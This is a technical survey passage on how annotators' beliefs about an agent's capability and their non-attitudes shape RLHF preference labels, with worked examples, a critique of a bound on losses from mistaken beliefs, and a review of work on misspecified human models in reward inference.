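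Collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias if strain keeps pushing them in the same direction. Annotators with the same employer and schedule may also be under similar strain. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 provide only as much independent information as 48 people, which makes the bias harder to measure but no larger.

All these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers repeatedly see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that RLHF annotators go through such a change, but suggest that it could happen if annotators carry strain over from moderation work or if the comparisons themselves involve distressing conversations. Their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after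 allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, or if individual annotators' choices didn't drift during a session.

Drift during a session wouldn't prove the hypothesis, however. An annotator who works for six hours gets tired, but she also sees hundreds of the model's answers and learns what it can do, and either could change her labels. To separate the two, developers could give some annotators a long break, which should reduce the effect of fatigue but leave their opinion of the model largely intact. They could move others to an unfamiliar model without telling them how good it is, which should unsettle their expectations but leave them just as tired.

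The driving experiment has the same ambiguity. The crash video may have made people anxious, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite psychological research in which people use their feelings as evidence when they judge something. Showing everyone the same crash would help here too, because both groups should then feel similarly anxious.

### Labels as survey answers

A more basic objection is that annotators may have no settled preference for a model to describe. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, citing D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026), argue that labels are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. They also cite Buyl and colleagues, who found that annotators have a lot of freedom in interpreting instructions to prefer helpful, harmless or honest answers, and often interpret them differently.

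*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies survey researchers' idea of a non-attitude, an answer to a question on which the person has no real opinion. Such answers don't predict the person's behaviour, don't fit with the person's related attitudes, and change from one occasion to the next. Even well-informed people give them when a question is new to them. The paper accepts that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and focuses more on ambiguous or value-laden comparisons.

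This gives another reading of the driving experiment. Most people have probably never considered whether a self-driving car should overtake on a particular bridge. If they have no existing opinion and decide on the spot, a video they watched a few minutes earlier may influence their answer. The effect would then be better evidence of how people answer unfamiliar questions than of their capability beliefs.

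Non-attitudes can't explain all the evidence. In the delivery task, the regret model predicted held-out labels better than chance, which it couldn't have done if people were answering at random. But Knox and colleagues had taught those participants exactly what everything in the task was worth, whereas people comparing two answers about euthanasia, or two ways of consoling a widow, have no such scoring system.

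Researchers could estimate how predictable an annotator's choices are by showing her the same pairs again a week later. If she makes the same choice only 60% of the time, no model of her beliefs can predict her individual choices much better than that. If she makes the same choice 90% of the time but the best model typically gives her choices a probability of 58%, her judgements have a stable pattern that the model doesn't capture. Researchers could then give her new information about the agent and repeat the comparisons to test whether that pattern depends partly on what she believes the agent can do.

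## Working out what annotators ought to believe about the agent

The driving study suggests that an annotator who doubts a car labels its clips differently from one who trusts it, but it doesn't establish which belief annotators ought to have. Dandekar and colleagues propose that they ought to have whatever beliefs lead to the best agent after training. Asking annotators to believe what is true is an incomplete standard, because training changes the agent, and the labels help to determine how.

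### The best policy that training can reach

Suppose developers have collected 500 pairs of clips. Annotators could label them in a huge number of ways, and each way would produce a policy after training. Dandekar and colleagues write $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ for the policy with the highest expected return among these policies. A capability belief is ideal if an annotator who follows the belief-based formula with that belief gives labels that lead to $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$.

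This policy need not be optimal for the task. The labels may be too few or too noisy, the neural network may be too simple to represent the best behaviour, or a robot's body may be less capable than people assume. Dandekar and colleagues accept that working out the ideal belief might require an oracle's knowledge, including how the environment works and how the learning algorithm responds to labels. They use the ideal to measure how far a real annotator's belief is from it.

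The running example shows how much the ideal label depends on the other pairs in the batch. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent currently loses at $s_{\text{risk}}$ with probability 0.7. If the batch contains only the comparison at $s_0$, training won't change what the agent does at $s_{\text{risk}}$. Taking the risk then returns $0.9\times(0.3-0.7)=-0.36$ on average, so the ideal label is "safe".

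If we add a comparison between winning and losing at $s_{\text{risk}}$, and the agent learns from it to win every time, then taking the risk returns 0.9 and the ideal label for the same two clips at $s_0$ becomes "risky". To choose the better label, the annotator needs to know what else the agent will learn, which the clips don't show.

She doesn't need to know it precisely, though. If labels contain no noise, any $q$ below 0.5 produces the label "risky". So an annotator who expects the agent to lose 49% of the time meets the standard just as well as one who knows that it will always win.

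### The cliff road

Dandekar and colleagues use their example of the cliff road and the inland road to show why annotators shouldn't always assume a perfect agent. An imperfect agent may drive the car over the edge while copying the clip, or later, because the clip left the car somewhere that requires skill.

They give no numbers, but some invented ones show the trade-off. Suppose that arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road is worth 8, and going over the edge is worth −100. The cliff road is better only if the car goes over the edge on fewer than about 1 trip in 55. An annotator who assumes perfect driving prefers the cliff road, and training follows her preference. If the car actually goes over the edge on 1 trip in 20, it averages 4.5 on the cliff road, compared with 8 on the inland road.

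Too much doubt also lowers the reward. If the car would go over the edge on only 1 trip in 100, the cliff road averages 8.9. An annotator who expects it to go over on 1 trip in 20 sends it inland, where it averages 0.9 less per trip.

Dandekar and colleagues say that annotators should assume optimal behaviour if they will give unlimited noiseless labels and the agent can represent any policy. The theorem by Knox and colleagues supports this, because unlimited labels based on regret identify the optimal policies. Their proof also covers noisy labels, since a learner with unlimited labels can see how often annotators choose each clip. Noise is therefore mainly a problem when labels are limited or the learner can't average over them. More labels don't fix limits in the agent itself, such as a car's steering being too imprecise for the cliff road.

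The belief-based formula captures only part of this example. Suppose both clips show whole trips from the same junction, every swerve is the car's own action, and the rest of the world is predictable. The advantages in each clip then add up to its return minus the value of the junction. Whatever the annotator thinks of the car, the cliff clip scores 10 minus that value and the inland clip scores 8 minus the same value. The formula therefore predicts that she will prefer the cliff road even if she is certain that the car would fall off it.

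No capability belief produces the better label for this pair, although Dandekar and colleagues state that ideal beliefs exist. Developers can avoid the problem by ending the clips just after the junction, while all the risk is still ahead. They could also model the swerves as part of the environment, like gusts of wind. Then even the regret model would favour the inland road for a car that often swerves, because the best possible driver would be subject to the same swerves.

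### How much a mistaken belief can cost

Theorem 4.3 in the paper limits the damage from a mistaken belief about one-step clips. The annotator's belief matches an ideal one except for a single action $a'$ in a single state $s'$. Dandekar and colleagues call the size of the difference the agent-labeler disagreement:

$$\delta=\big|Q^{\pi^*_{\text{belief}}}(s',a')-Q^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s',a')\big|$$

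Here $\pi^*_{\text{belief}}$ is the policy imagined by an annotator with an ideal belief. If several beliefs are ideal, they use the smallest disagreement. They also assume that labels contain no noise, that the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, and that training produces a policy that picks one action per state and agrees with every label. If $\pi^\delta_{\text{post}}$ is the policy trained on the mistaken annotator's labels, the theorem is

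$$J(\pi^\delta_{\text{post}})\ \ge\ J(\pi^*_{\text{post}})-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected return.

The proof first turns labels into a policy. Without noise, an annotator who compares two actions in the same state always prefers the one with the higher $Q^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}$. The proof assumes that the pairs cover enough actions in every state to reveal the one she values most, so a policy that agrees with all her labels takes that action.

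Her belief is ideal everywhere except at $s'$, so the two trained policies can differ only there. A small disagreement may not change which action she ranks first, in which case there is no loss.

If it does change her favourite, the next step adds up the cost over a whole run. Dandekar and colleagues use a known identity, which they credit to Kakade and Langford and to Schulman and colleagues:

$$J(\pi^\delta_{\text{post}})-J(\pi^*_{\text{post}})=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\Big[A^{\pi^*_{\text{post}}}\big(s,\pi^\delta_{\text{post}}(s)\big)\Big]$$

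The distribution $d$ gives the share of discounted time that the mistaken policy spends in each state. To compare the policies using the identity, we follow the mistaken one and record, at every step, how much worse its action is than that of $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$. The policies differ only at $s'$, so only visits to $s'$ contribute.

The proof then limits the cost of one visit. Suppose the annotator overrates $a'$ by $\delta$ and so ranks it above the action $a^*$ that $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ would take. Then

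$$Q^{\pi^*_{\text{belief}}}(s',a')+\delta\ \ge\ Q^{\pi^*_{\text{belief}}}(s',a^*)$$

so the ideal belief can't rank $a^*$ above $a'$ by more than $\delta$. The same reasoning works if she instead underrates $a^*$. The proof takes $\delta$ as the most that a visit can cost.

Finally, the agent can spend at most all its time in $s'$. The weights of all the steps in an endless run add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when the discount factor is 0.9, so the largest possible loss is $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

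An annotator may be wrong about many actions at once. If every estimate is off by at most $\delta$, she may overrate a bad action by $\delta$ and underrate a good one by $\delta$, so a wrong choice can lose up to $2\delta$ per visit. The total loss is then at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

### Rare states and noisy labels

The limit is usually much larger than the loss, because few agents spend all their time in one state. Dandekar and colleagues also give a version that weights the disagreement in each state by how often the agent visits it. A wrong belief about a junction that a car passes once per trip can do far less damage than a wrong belief about how closely to follow other cars. But developers can measure these visits only after training, because the weights depend on where the agent goes once it has been trained on the mistaken labels.

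They also extend the theorem to noisy labels. Noise causes its own losses, since even an annotator with an ideal belief sometimes picks the worse clip. In the running example, suppose the trained agent will always win at $s_{\text{risk}}$ and the annotator knows this. The scores at $s_0$ differ by 0.9, so with a temperature of 1 she still picks the safe clip 29% of the time. If training followed a single label from her, the expected return would be 0.64 instead of 0.9. Collecting several labels for the same pair would reduce this loss.

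Noise can also make an exaggerated belief better than an accurate one. Suppose the trained agent will lose at $s_{\text{risk}}$ 40% of the time, but the risk is still worth taking because it returns 0.18 on average. An annotator who knows the true figure picks the risky clip only 54% of the time because the scores are close. An annotator who thinks the agent never loses picks it 71% of the time. Although her belief is a worse forecast, it is better by the results-based standard, at least if training uses only a few labels. In a larger task, the same overconfidence could produce wrong labels elsewhere.

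### Checking the theorem on the running example

The theorem fails in a simple case if "ideal" means any belief that leads to the best policy. The following check, which is not from the paper, uses the running example with a discount factor of 0.9, noiseless labels at both $s_0$ and $s_{\text{risk}}$, and an agent that follows every label. The annotator's beliefs don't affect her choice between winning and losing, so the agent learns to win.

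At $s_0$, she values the risky action at $0.9(1-2q)$ and the safe action at 0. If she believes $q=0.51$, the risky action seems to be worth −0.018, so she labels "safe" and the trained agent gets 0. If she believes $q=0.49$, the risky action seems to be worth 0.018, so she labels "risky" and the trained agent takes the risk, wins and gets 0.9.

Since no labels can do better than 0.9, the belief that $q=0.49$ is ideal by the results-based definition. The two beliefs disagree by 0.036, and only about one action in one state, as the theorem requires. By the theorem, the loss should therefore be at most $0.036/0.1=0.36$, but it is actually 0.9.

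Choosing beliefs even closer to 0.5 makes the failure worse. With $q=0.501$ and $q=0.499$, the theorem's bound on the loss is 0.036, but the actual loss is still 0.9. Replacing $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a larger constant would not fix this, because the disagreement can be arbitrarily small.

The proof goes wrong when it bounds the loss from a visit. It shows that the two actions have nearly equal value under the ideal belief, then assumes that the trained agent would actually get nearly the same return from either. An annotator who believes that $q=0.49$ gives the right label, but she thinks the risky action is better by only 0.018 when it is actually better by 0.9. The distance to the nearest ideal belief measures the smallest change in an annotator's belief that would make her label correctly, which has no fixed relation to the loss from a wrong label.

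The theorem holds if an ideal belief must also be accurate about the best agent that training can produce. That agent always wins, so the ideal belief is $q=0$ and the risky action is worth 0.9. The annotator who believes $q=0.51$ then has a disagreement of 0.918, and the bound on the loss is 9.18, which is correct but of little use. Weighting the disagreement by state visits lowers the bound to 0.918, just above the actual loss of 0.9, because the agent is in $s_0$ only at the first step, which is a tenth of its discounted time.

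The wording of the definitions supports the results-based reading. Dandekar and colleagues describe a set of beliefs that lead to the best reachable policy, and their rule for choosing the smallest disagreement is needed only if the set can contain several beliefs. Other parts of the paper fit the accurate reading better. Dandekar and colleagues define the imagined policy as the annotator's estimate of the agent after training, and an estimate can be wrong even if it produces the right label. In their version of the running example, the ideal belief is that the agent has more than a 50% chance of losing, and they infer from this that it will in fact lose more often than it wins. The proof also depends on the accurate reading, because it uses the ideal belief to calculate real returns.

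The simplest correction would therefore be to require that annotators' beliefs be accurate. With noiseless one-step labels, an annotator with an accurate belief about the best reachable agent gives labels that lead to that agent, and by definition no labels could lead to a better one. The exaggeration example shows that this can fail when labels are noisy, so anyone who adopts the correction has to say whether they prefer accurate beliefs or better results when the two conflict.

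The theorem's other assumptions limit what developers can learn from it about weak agents. If noiseless labels compare every action in every state and the policy is an unrestricted table, the best reachable policy is optimal. Annotators would then be right to believe that the agent will be perfect, which is the assumption that the cliff road was meant to cast doubt on. Developers can use the theorem to model a weaker agent only if the labels cannot affect some of its behaviour, as when the batch contains no comparison at $s_{\text{risk}}$ and the agent goes on losing 70% of the time.

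The proof needs a small change to cover that case, with both policies behaving identically wherever there are no labels. If an annotator wrongly believes that $q=0.3$, she values the risky action at 0.36 when its true value is −0.36, so her disagreement is 0.72. Sending the agent to $s_{\text{risk}}$ loses 0.36, which is within the limit even after weighting by visits.

### Matching and mismatched beliefs on a grid

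Dandekar and colleagues also tested the standard with simulated annotators on a seven-by-seven grid. They varied how noisy the agent was and how noisy the annotator believed it to be, then compared the returns of the trained agents. They conclude that beliefs closest to the ideal typically gave the best results, and that assuming an optimal agent was often a mistake.

Some of the results don't fit this pattern. When the agent's noise was 0.1, an annotator who was too optimistic about the agent produced a return of 3.11, while an annotator whose belief matched the agent produced 1.47. When the agent had no noise, returns didn't fall steadily as disagreement increased.

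The uneven results for the noiseless agent are compatible with the theory, because the theorem limits only the worst loss for a given disagreement. A large disagreement need not cause a large loss. Suppose an annotator underrates the better of two roads and therefore picks the wrong one. If she underrated the other road just as much, her beliefs would be further from the ideal overall, but her label would be right, because labels depend only on which action the annotator ranks higher.

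The result at a noise of 0.1 is harder to explain. If noiseless labels covered every action in every state, and the annotator had in mind the best policy for an agent with that much noise, she would rank first the actions that such an agent should attempt, and no other belief could do better. The optimistic belief could have done better only if at least one of these conditions failed. The pairs may have left gaps, the learner may have made errors, or the annotator may have imagined a policy that was not the best one for a noisy agent. Noise in the labels could also favour optimism, as it does when an exaggerated belief makes a correct but narrow preference more reliable.

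Under the results-based definition, whichever belief produced the highest return is closest to ideal, even if it misdescribes the agent, so this finding can't count against the ideal. It does count against the practical advice that developers would like to draw from the theory, which is to give annotators an accurate picture of the agent. That advice seems right on the whole, but on this grid following it would sometimes have cut the return by more than half.

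The grid may also understate how much beliefs matter in longer tasks. Dandekar and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.7, so a reward ten steps later counts for about 3% as much as an immediate one. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would count for about 90% as much. With their discount factor, an annotator's beliefs about the distant future could be badly wrong without changing many labels.

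### Three agents an annotator might imagine

An annotator in a real project has no list of possible labellings to compare, so she needs something simpler to imagine. She could judge each clip as if one of three agents would take over: a perfect agent, the current agent, or the agent she expects to exist after training. The table applies each assumption to the running example. When she labels the clips, the agent loses at $s_{\text{risk}}$ 70% of the time. It then either learns to win every time or doesn't improve.

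| Agent she imagines | Her label at $s_0$ | Return if the agent learns to win | Return if it doesn't improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | risky | 0.9 | −0.36 |
| Current | safe | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, correctly forecast | risky if it will learn, otherwise safe | 0.9 | 0 |

A correct forecast is never worse than the other two here, but it is the hardest to make. An annotator who is unsure whether the agent will improve can use her expected value of $q$, because the return is linear in $q$. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent will learn to win, her expected $q$ is $0.6\times0.7=0.42$, and she should choose the risky clip. In this example, she should choose it whenever she puts that chance above two in seven.

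The current agent is the easiest of the three to imagine accurately because annotators can observe it. There is evidence that people judge actions against it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told participants that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. In the first two rounds, the bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route.

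Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). They all saw the dog take the same first step in the third round, but their average rating of it was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The average for bad dogs differed significantly from each of the other two.

MacGlashan and colleagues model human feedback as the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions in one state are worth 0, 6 and 10. While the agent always chooses the worst, the middle action has an advantage of 6 and earns praise. Once the agent has learned to choose the best, the middle action has an advantage of −4 and earns punishment.

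The experiment supports this model only in part. When an alright dog repeats its usual step, the advantage is zero because the step is neither better nor worse than what the dog normally does. Participants still punished it at least as severely as they punished the good dog for getting worse. They may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with what they wanted it to do, as well as with what it usually did.

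### One round of improvement

If annotators do judge by the current agent, their labels can still improve it. Suppose their noiseless labels cover every action in every state. An agent that follows the labels will then use the policy

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(s)=\arg\max_a Q^{\pi_{\text{now}}}(s,a)$$

Reinforcement-learning textbooks call this operation policy improvement. None of the chosen actions has a negative advantage under the current policy, because the best action in a state can't be worse than the policy's average there. The identity in the proof of Theorem 4.3 then implies that the new policy's return is at least as high as the old one's.

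One such step may leave the agent well short of the best policy it could reach. In the running example, the annotator knows that the agent now loses 70% of the time, so she values the risky action at −0.36 and labels "safe". She also labels winning as better than losing. After training on both labels, the agent would win at $s_{\text{risk}}$ but never goes there, so it gets 0. If she labels the clips again with the improved agent in mind, the risky action is worth 0.9, so she changes her first label. The second round of training then produces the best policy.

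With more rounds, this procedure becomes policy iteration, a standard method that reaches an optimal policy in any finite task if every round covers every choice. An annotator who judges by the current agent can therefore eventually do as well as one who forecasts perfectly. But she must keep her beliefs up to date, and the developers must replace her old labels instead of pooling them with the new ones.

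The annotator can watch the current agent closely and still be wrong about the one ability that matters, its ability to win from $s_{\text{risk}}$. After the first round, the agent always plays safe. If she watches only its ordinary runs, she never sees it reach $s_{\text{risk}}$ and has no reason to revise her view that it usually loses there.

### Whether low expectations hold an agent back

So far, developers have collected labels at $s_{\text{risk}}$ regardless of what the agent does, and the agent has learned to win from them. But in many projects, the agent's behaviour determines which clips annotators see. A pessimistic label at $s_0$ can then stop the agent from visiting $s_{\text{risk}}$, so annotators no longer see clips from there and the agent never learns to win. The annotator's low opinion of the agent remains accurate because her own labels prevented it from improving.

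MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH that learns from feedback on the agent's current policy. It changes the policy directly after each piece of feedback, making an action more likely after praise and less likely after punishment. They show that if people's feedback matches the advantage, COACH converges, but only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

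Always playing safe is a local optimum in the running example if the agent would lose at $s_{\text{risk}}$ more than half the time. Taking the risk slightly more often would lower its return, and getting slightly better at $s_{\text{risk}}$ would have no effect because it never goes there. To improve, the agent would have to make large changes to both at once. Policy iteration avoids getting stuck this way because it collects labels in every state, including those the agent never visits.

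Dandekar and colleagues' standard doesn't address this problem, because they define the ideal for a fixed set of pairs. If the current batch contains only the comparison at $s_0$, the ideal label is "safe", since the agent trained on this batch will keep losing. But suppose the next batch will come from the agent's own runs. Labelling "risky" now would send the agent to $s_{\text{risk}}$, where annotators could teach it to win. If that took 100 runs at an average return of −0.36, the total return from practice would be −36. An agent that then won every time would make up for this in 40 runs, so "risky" could be the right label for the project even though it is wrong for this batch.

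The case for optimism depends on what limits the agent. Dandekar and colleagues mention limited data and physical limitations among the causes of poor performance. An annotator who marks down a manoeuvre because the car has had little practice may keep it from getting the practice it needs. If the car's brakes are too weak for the manoeuvre, more practice won't help, and she is right to mark it down.

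Optimism is also harmful if the agent has to fail in the real world to learn. A hundred losses in a game do little harm, but no one would let a car go over a cliff a hundred times. Developers can decide separately where to train the car and where to drive it. They can start some simulated runs on the cliff road and collect labels on those runs, while the real car keeps driving inland. The car can then learn the harder road even if every annotator still prefers the inland road at the junction.

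## Choosing between a descriptive and an idealised annotator model

When an annotator chooses an inland route for the car because she doubts its steering, developers have to infer what she wants from her label and decide what label she should have given. The first task, decoding, requires a descriptive model that matches how she actually judges. The second, choosing a standard, requires a model of an idealised annotator, who may judge quite differently.

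Developers go wrong if they use the idealised annotator model to interpret labels, because an annotator's beliefs shape her labels whether or not she ought to hold them. In the running example, the annotator expects the agent to lose 70% of the time, so she usually picks the safe clip. Suppose the agent will win every time after training. A developer who thinks the annotator should have known this might fit her labels with the regret model. The developer would then mistake her doubt for a dislike of winning.

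It is safer to decode first, using her real estimate of 0.7 and the extra comparison between winning and losing. The developers can then replace her estimate with the one their standard recommends and calculate the resulting label. With the true figure, she would usually pick the risky clip. If they later change the standard, they can redo this calculation without decoding again.

Developers who train an agent on a recovered reward function are applying a standard for what the labels should have been, even if they never consider the question, because they keep the annotator's wants and discard her beliefs. Developers also need a standard when they fit a policy directly to labels, write instructions for annotators, or check the quality of the annotators' work.

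Developers can test whether assuming that an annotator's estimate is 0.7 predicts her unseen labels better than assuming it is 0, but they can't use such a test to decide whether she should have labelled by her own estimate, the true one, or whichever would have trained the best agent. The choice is less pressing if annotators give the same labels before and after learning the agent's record, because it then doesn't matter whether developers correct the annotators' beliefs about that record.

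### Why behaviour does not separate wants from errors

Decoding is harder than the running example suggests, because behaviour alone doesn't show which parts of it are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by modelling a person as two parts. A reward function $R$ represents what she wants, and a planner $p$ is everything that turns her wants into behaviour, including her beliefs, biases and slips. Observers see only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

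For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if observers know what the person would do in every situation.

The annotator in the running example picks the safe clip over the risky one 60% of the time, and winning over losing 88% of the time. At least four explanations of her choices predict exactly these rates.

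| What she wants | How she labels |
|---|---|
| The agent to win (a win is worth 1, a loss −1) | Expects the agent to lose 70% of the time, and tends to pick the clip with the higher score |
| The agent to lose (a loss is worth 1, a win −1) | Expects the same, but tends to pick the clip with the lower score |
| Nothing | Follows a habit that happens to produce these proportions |
| To give these labels in these proportions | Does what she wants |

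The extra comparison between winning and losing showed what the annotator wants only because the logistic rule assumes that she tends to pick the clip she scores higher. If she tends to pick the clip she scores lower, no further comparison can reveal it, because someone who wants the opposite and picks the higher-scored clip would give the same labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more natural example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. She may instead be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help, but they point out that anyone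 who interprets her play is already assuming a great deal about how people act on what they want.

Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every account needs enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The last two accounts in the table contain little else, so they are about as short as possible. The account in which she wants the agent to lose needs only two more minus signs than the one in which she wants it to win.

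A believable account of a real person would be much longer. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the account would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples and present it as a conjecture. Their result also assumes a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly.

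Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's wants or rationality that observation can't supply. They compare this to Hume's argument that facts never imply what ought to be. Without such assumptions, the learner risks a large loss. For any policy an agent follows on a person's behalf, some reward function fits that person's behaviour but makes the policy fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

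### The assumptions inside the alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy's theorem, which recovers an annotator's wants even if her beliefs are false, is compatible with this result because the theorem's axioms are normative assumptions. One axiom is that she prefers a clip exactly when she would prefer the future she imagines following from it. This excludes an annotator who wants the agent to lose and labels backwards.

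We could not tell from the annotator's labels that she violates the axiom. Suppose that $(r,V)$ correctly describes what she wants and expects, but she always picks the clip with the lower bootstrapped return. The pair $(-r,-V)$ then fits every label, so a learner that relies on the axioms will accept this pair and train an agent to do the opposite of what she wants.

If the annotator prefers clip A to B, B to C, and C to A, no pair of functions can reproduce her choices, so at least one axiom must be false. But consistent labels don't show that the axioms are true.

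Few developers will worry about annotators who label everything backwards, but ordinary faults raise the same problem. Suppose an annotator keeps marking down slow, careful driving. She may care about arriving early, or she may be impatient in a way she would disown if somebody pointed it out. Her labels could fit either account. To interpret them, developers must decide whether her impatience is part of what she wants or an error in pursuing it, so even a descriptive model involves a normative choice.

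### When the assumed model is wrong

Much of the research on wrong decoders concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from people's actions. Its standard model of noisy behaviour, the Boltzmann model, makes the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks better actions. Under the regret model, an annotator comparing two actions from the same state chooses by the same rule, so the findings are relevant to labels too.

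Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify which errors in the assumed model are harmless if the learner has unlimited data. Their weaker test of success requires the learned reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, while the stricter test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes perfect behaviour can't tolerate any error in that assumption. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model still finds the optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But it ranks all policies correctly only if it is wrong only about how noisy the person is. The doubtful annotator in the running example doesn't meet even the weaker of these conditions, because she usually picks the safe action when a perfect agent would take the risk.

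None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how the environment works or about the discount factor. Suppose a driver can have 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. On reflection she would use a discount factor of 0.9, making the later reward worth 2.43 points now. While driving, she acts as if the factor were 0.5, making it worth only 0.75, so she takes the 1 point. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 will infer that the later reward is less than about 1.23 points and train an agent to make the same mistake.

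Skalse and Abate note that these results require exact agreement, and that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to similar policies. They later studied degrees of error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also ask how large the error can be. They first show that a tiny mistake in the model can ruin the inference. Suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and her choice depends on a single number that describes her preferences. She follows the assumed model, except that if her number is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a very narrow range around 0.9. If this range is narrow enough, the model is still almost perfect on average. But if the only recorded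 choice is 0.9, the best explanation is that her number is close to 0, while the learner infers that it is close to 1.

This person is wrong in exactly the place where the data happens to fall, which is unlikely in practice. Hong and colleagues therefore add an assumption that rules out such sudden jumps. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. With this assumption, the average error has a limit:

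$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the parameters of the true reward function, and $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters the learner infers. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the rewards. The term on the right measures how badly the assumed model $\tilde\pi$ predicts the person's real policy $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations she meets.

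They also prove that this prediction error is at most $2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}\Delta_P/(1-\gamma)^2$ for a person with false beliefs about the environment, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\Delta_P$ is the size of the false belief. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, misjudging one outcome by one percentage point gives a bound of 16, which is far too high to show that the error is small. The theorem is useful because it shows that the bound approaches zero as the model approaches the truth.

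Hong and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds where moves went astray 30% of the time. Their simulated people either underestimated this risk or cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, small errors in the learner's model of these people led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved as its model of them moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

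This is encouraging, but the learner's model moved directly towards the right answer, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias may leave others in place. Improving the model can also lower the upper bound on the error without reducing the error itself. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model of the person would identify a unique reward function, so their theorem doesn't address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

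Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), found that modelling the right type of irrationality is often enough. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, assuming Boltzmann behaviour when people were irrational in some other way did great harm. In many cases, a learner given the type of irrationality but not its strength did much better. For example, a learner that models the impatient driver as impatient, but with a factor of 0.6 instead of 0.5, infers that the later reward is below 2.8 points, which is still wrong but much closer to 3 than 1.23 is.

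Hong and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues also found that a person with a known irrationality can reveal more about her preferences than a perfectly rational one. For example, someone who always picks her preferred drink shows that she likes coffee more than tea, but not by how much. If she instead follows the logistic rule with a temperature of 1 and picks coffee 73% of the time, a learner can work out that coffee is worth 1 point more to her than tea. The learner must know the temperature to do this, so the finding is a reason to model errors accurately rather than to want more of them.

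### Reading labels literally or as lessons

Annotators who think their labels will teach a system may choose differently from those who simply report what they prefer. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if she pursues her goal directly, and pedagogic if she chooses actions that will help a robot learn it. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are pedagogic. Milli and Dragan ask which assumption is safer if developers don't know which kind of person the robot is learning from.

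Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with a probability of one half that it may. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one in three, but a pedagogic robot rules it out. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot has become certain on weak evidence.

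Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any task in which person and robot share a goal. They rank the four possible pairs by how well person and robot do together, from best to worst, although neighbouring pairs may tie:

1. a pedagogic person with a pedagogic robot
2. a pedagogic person with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a pedagogic robot

Each robot is the best possible match for the person it assumes, so a literal person does at least as well with the literal robot as with the pedagogic one. A pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one is therefore never worse than mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one.

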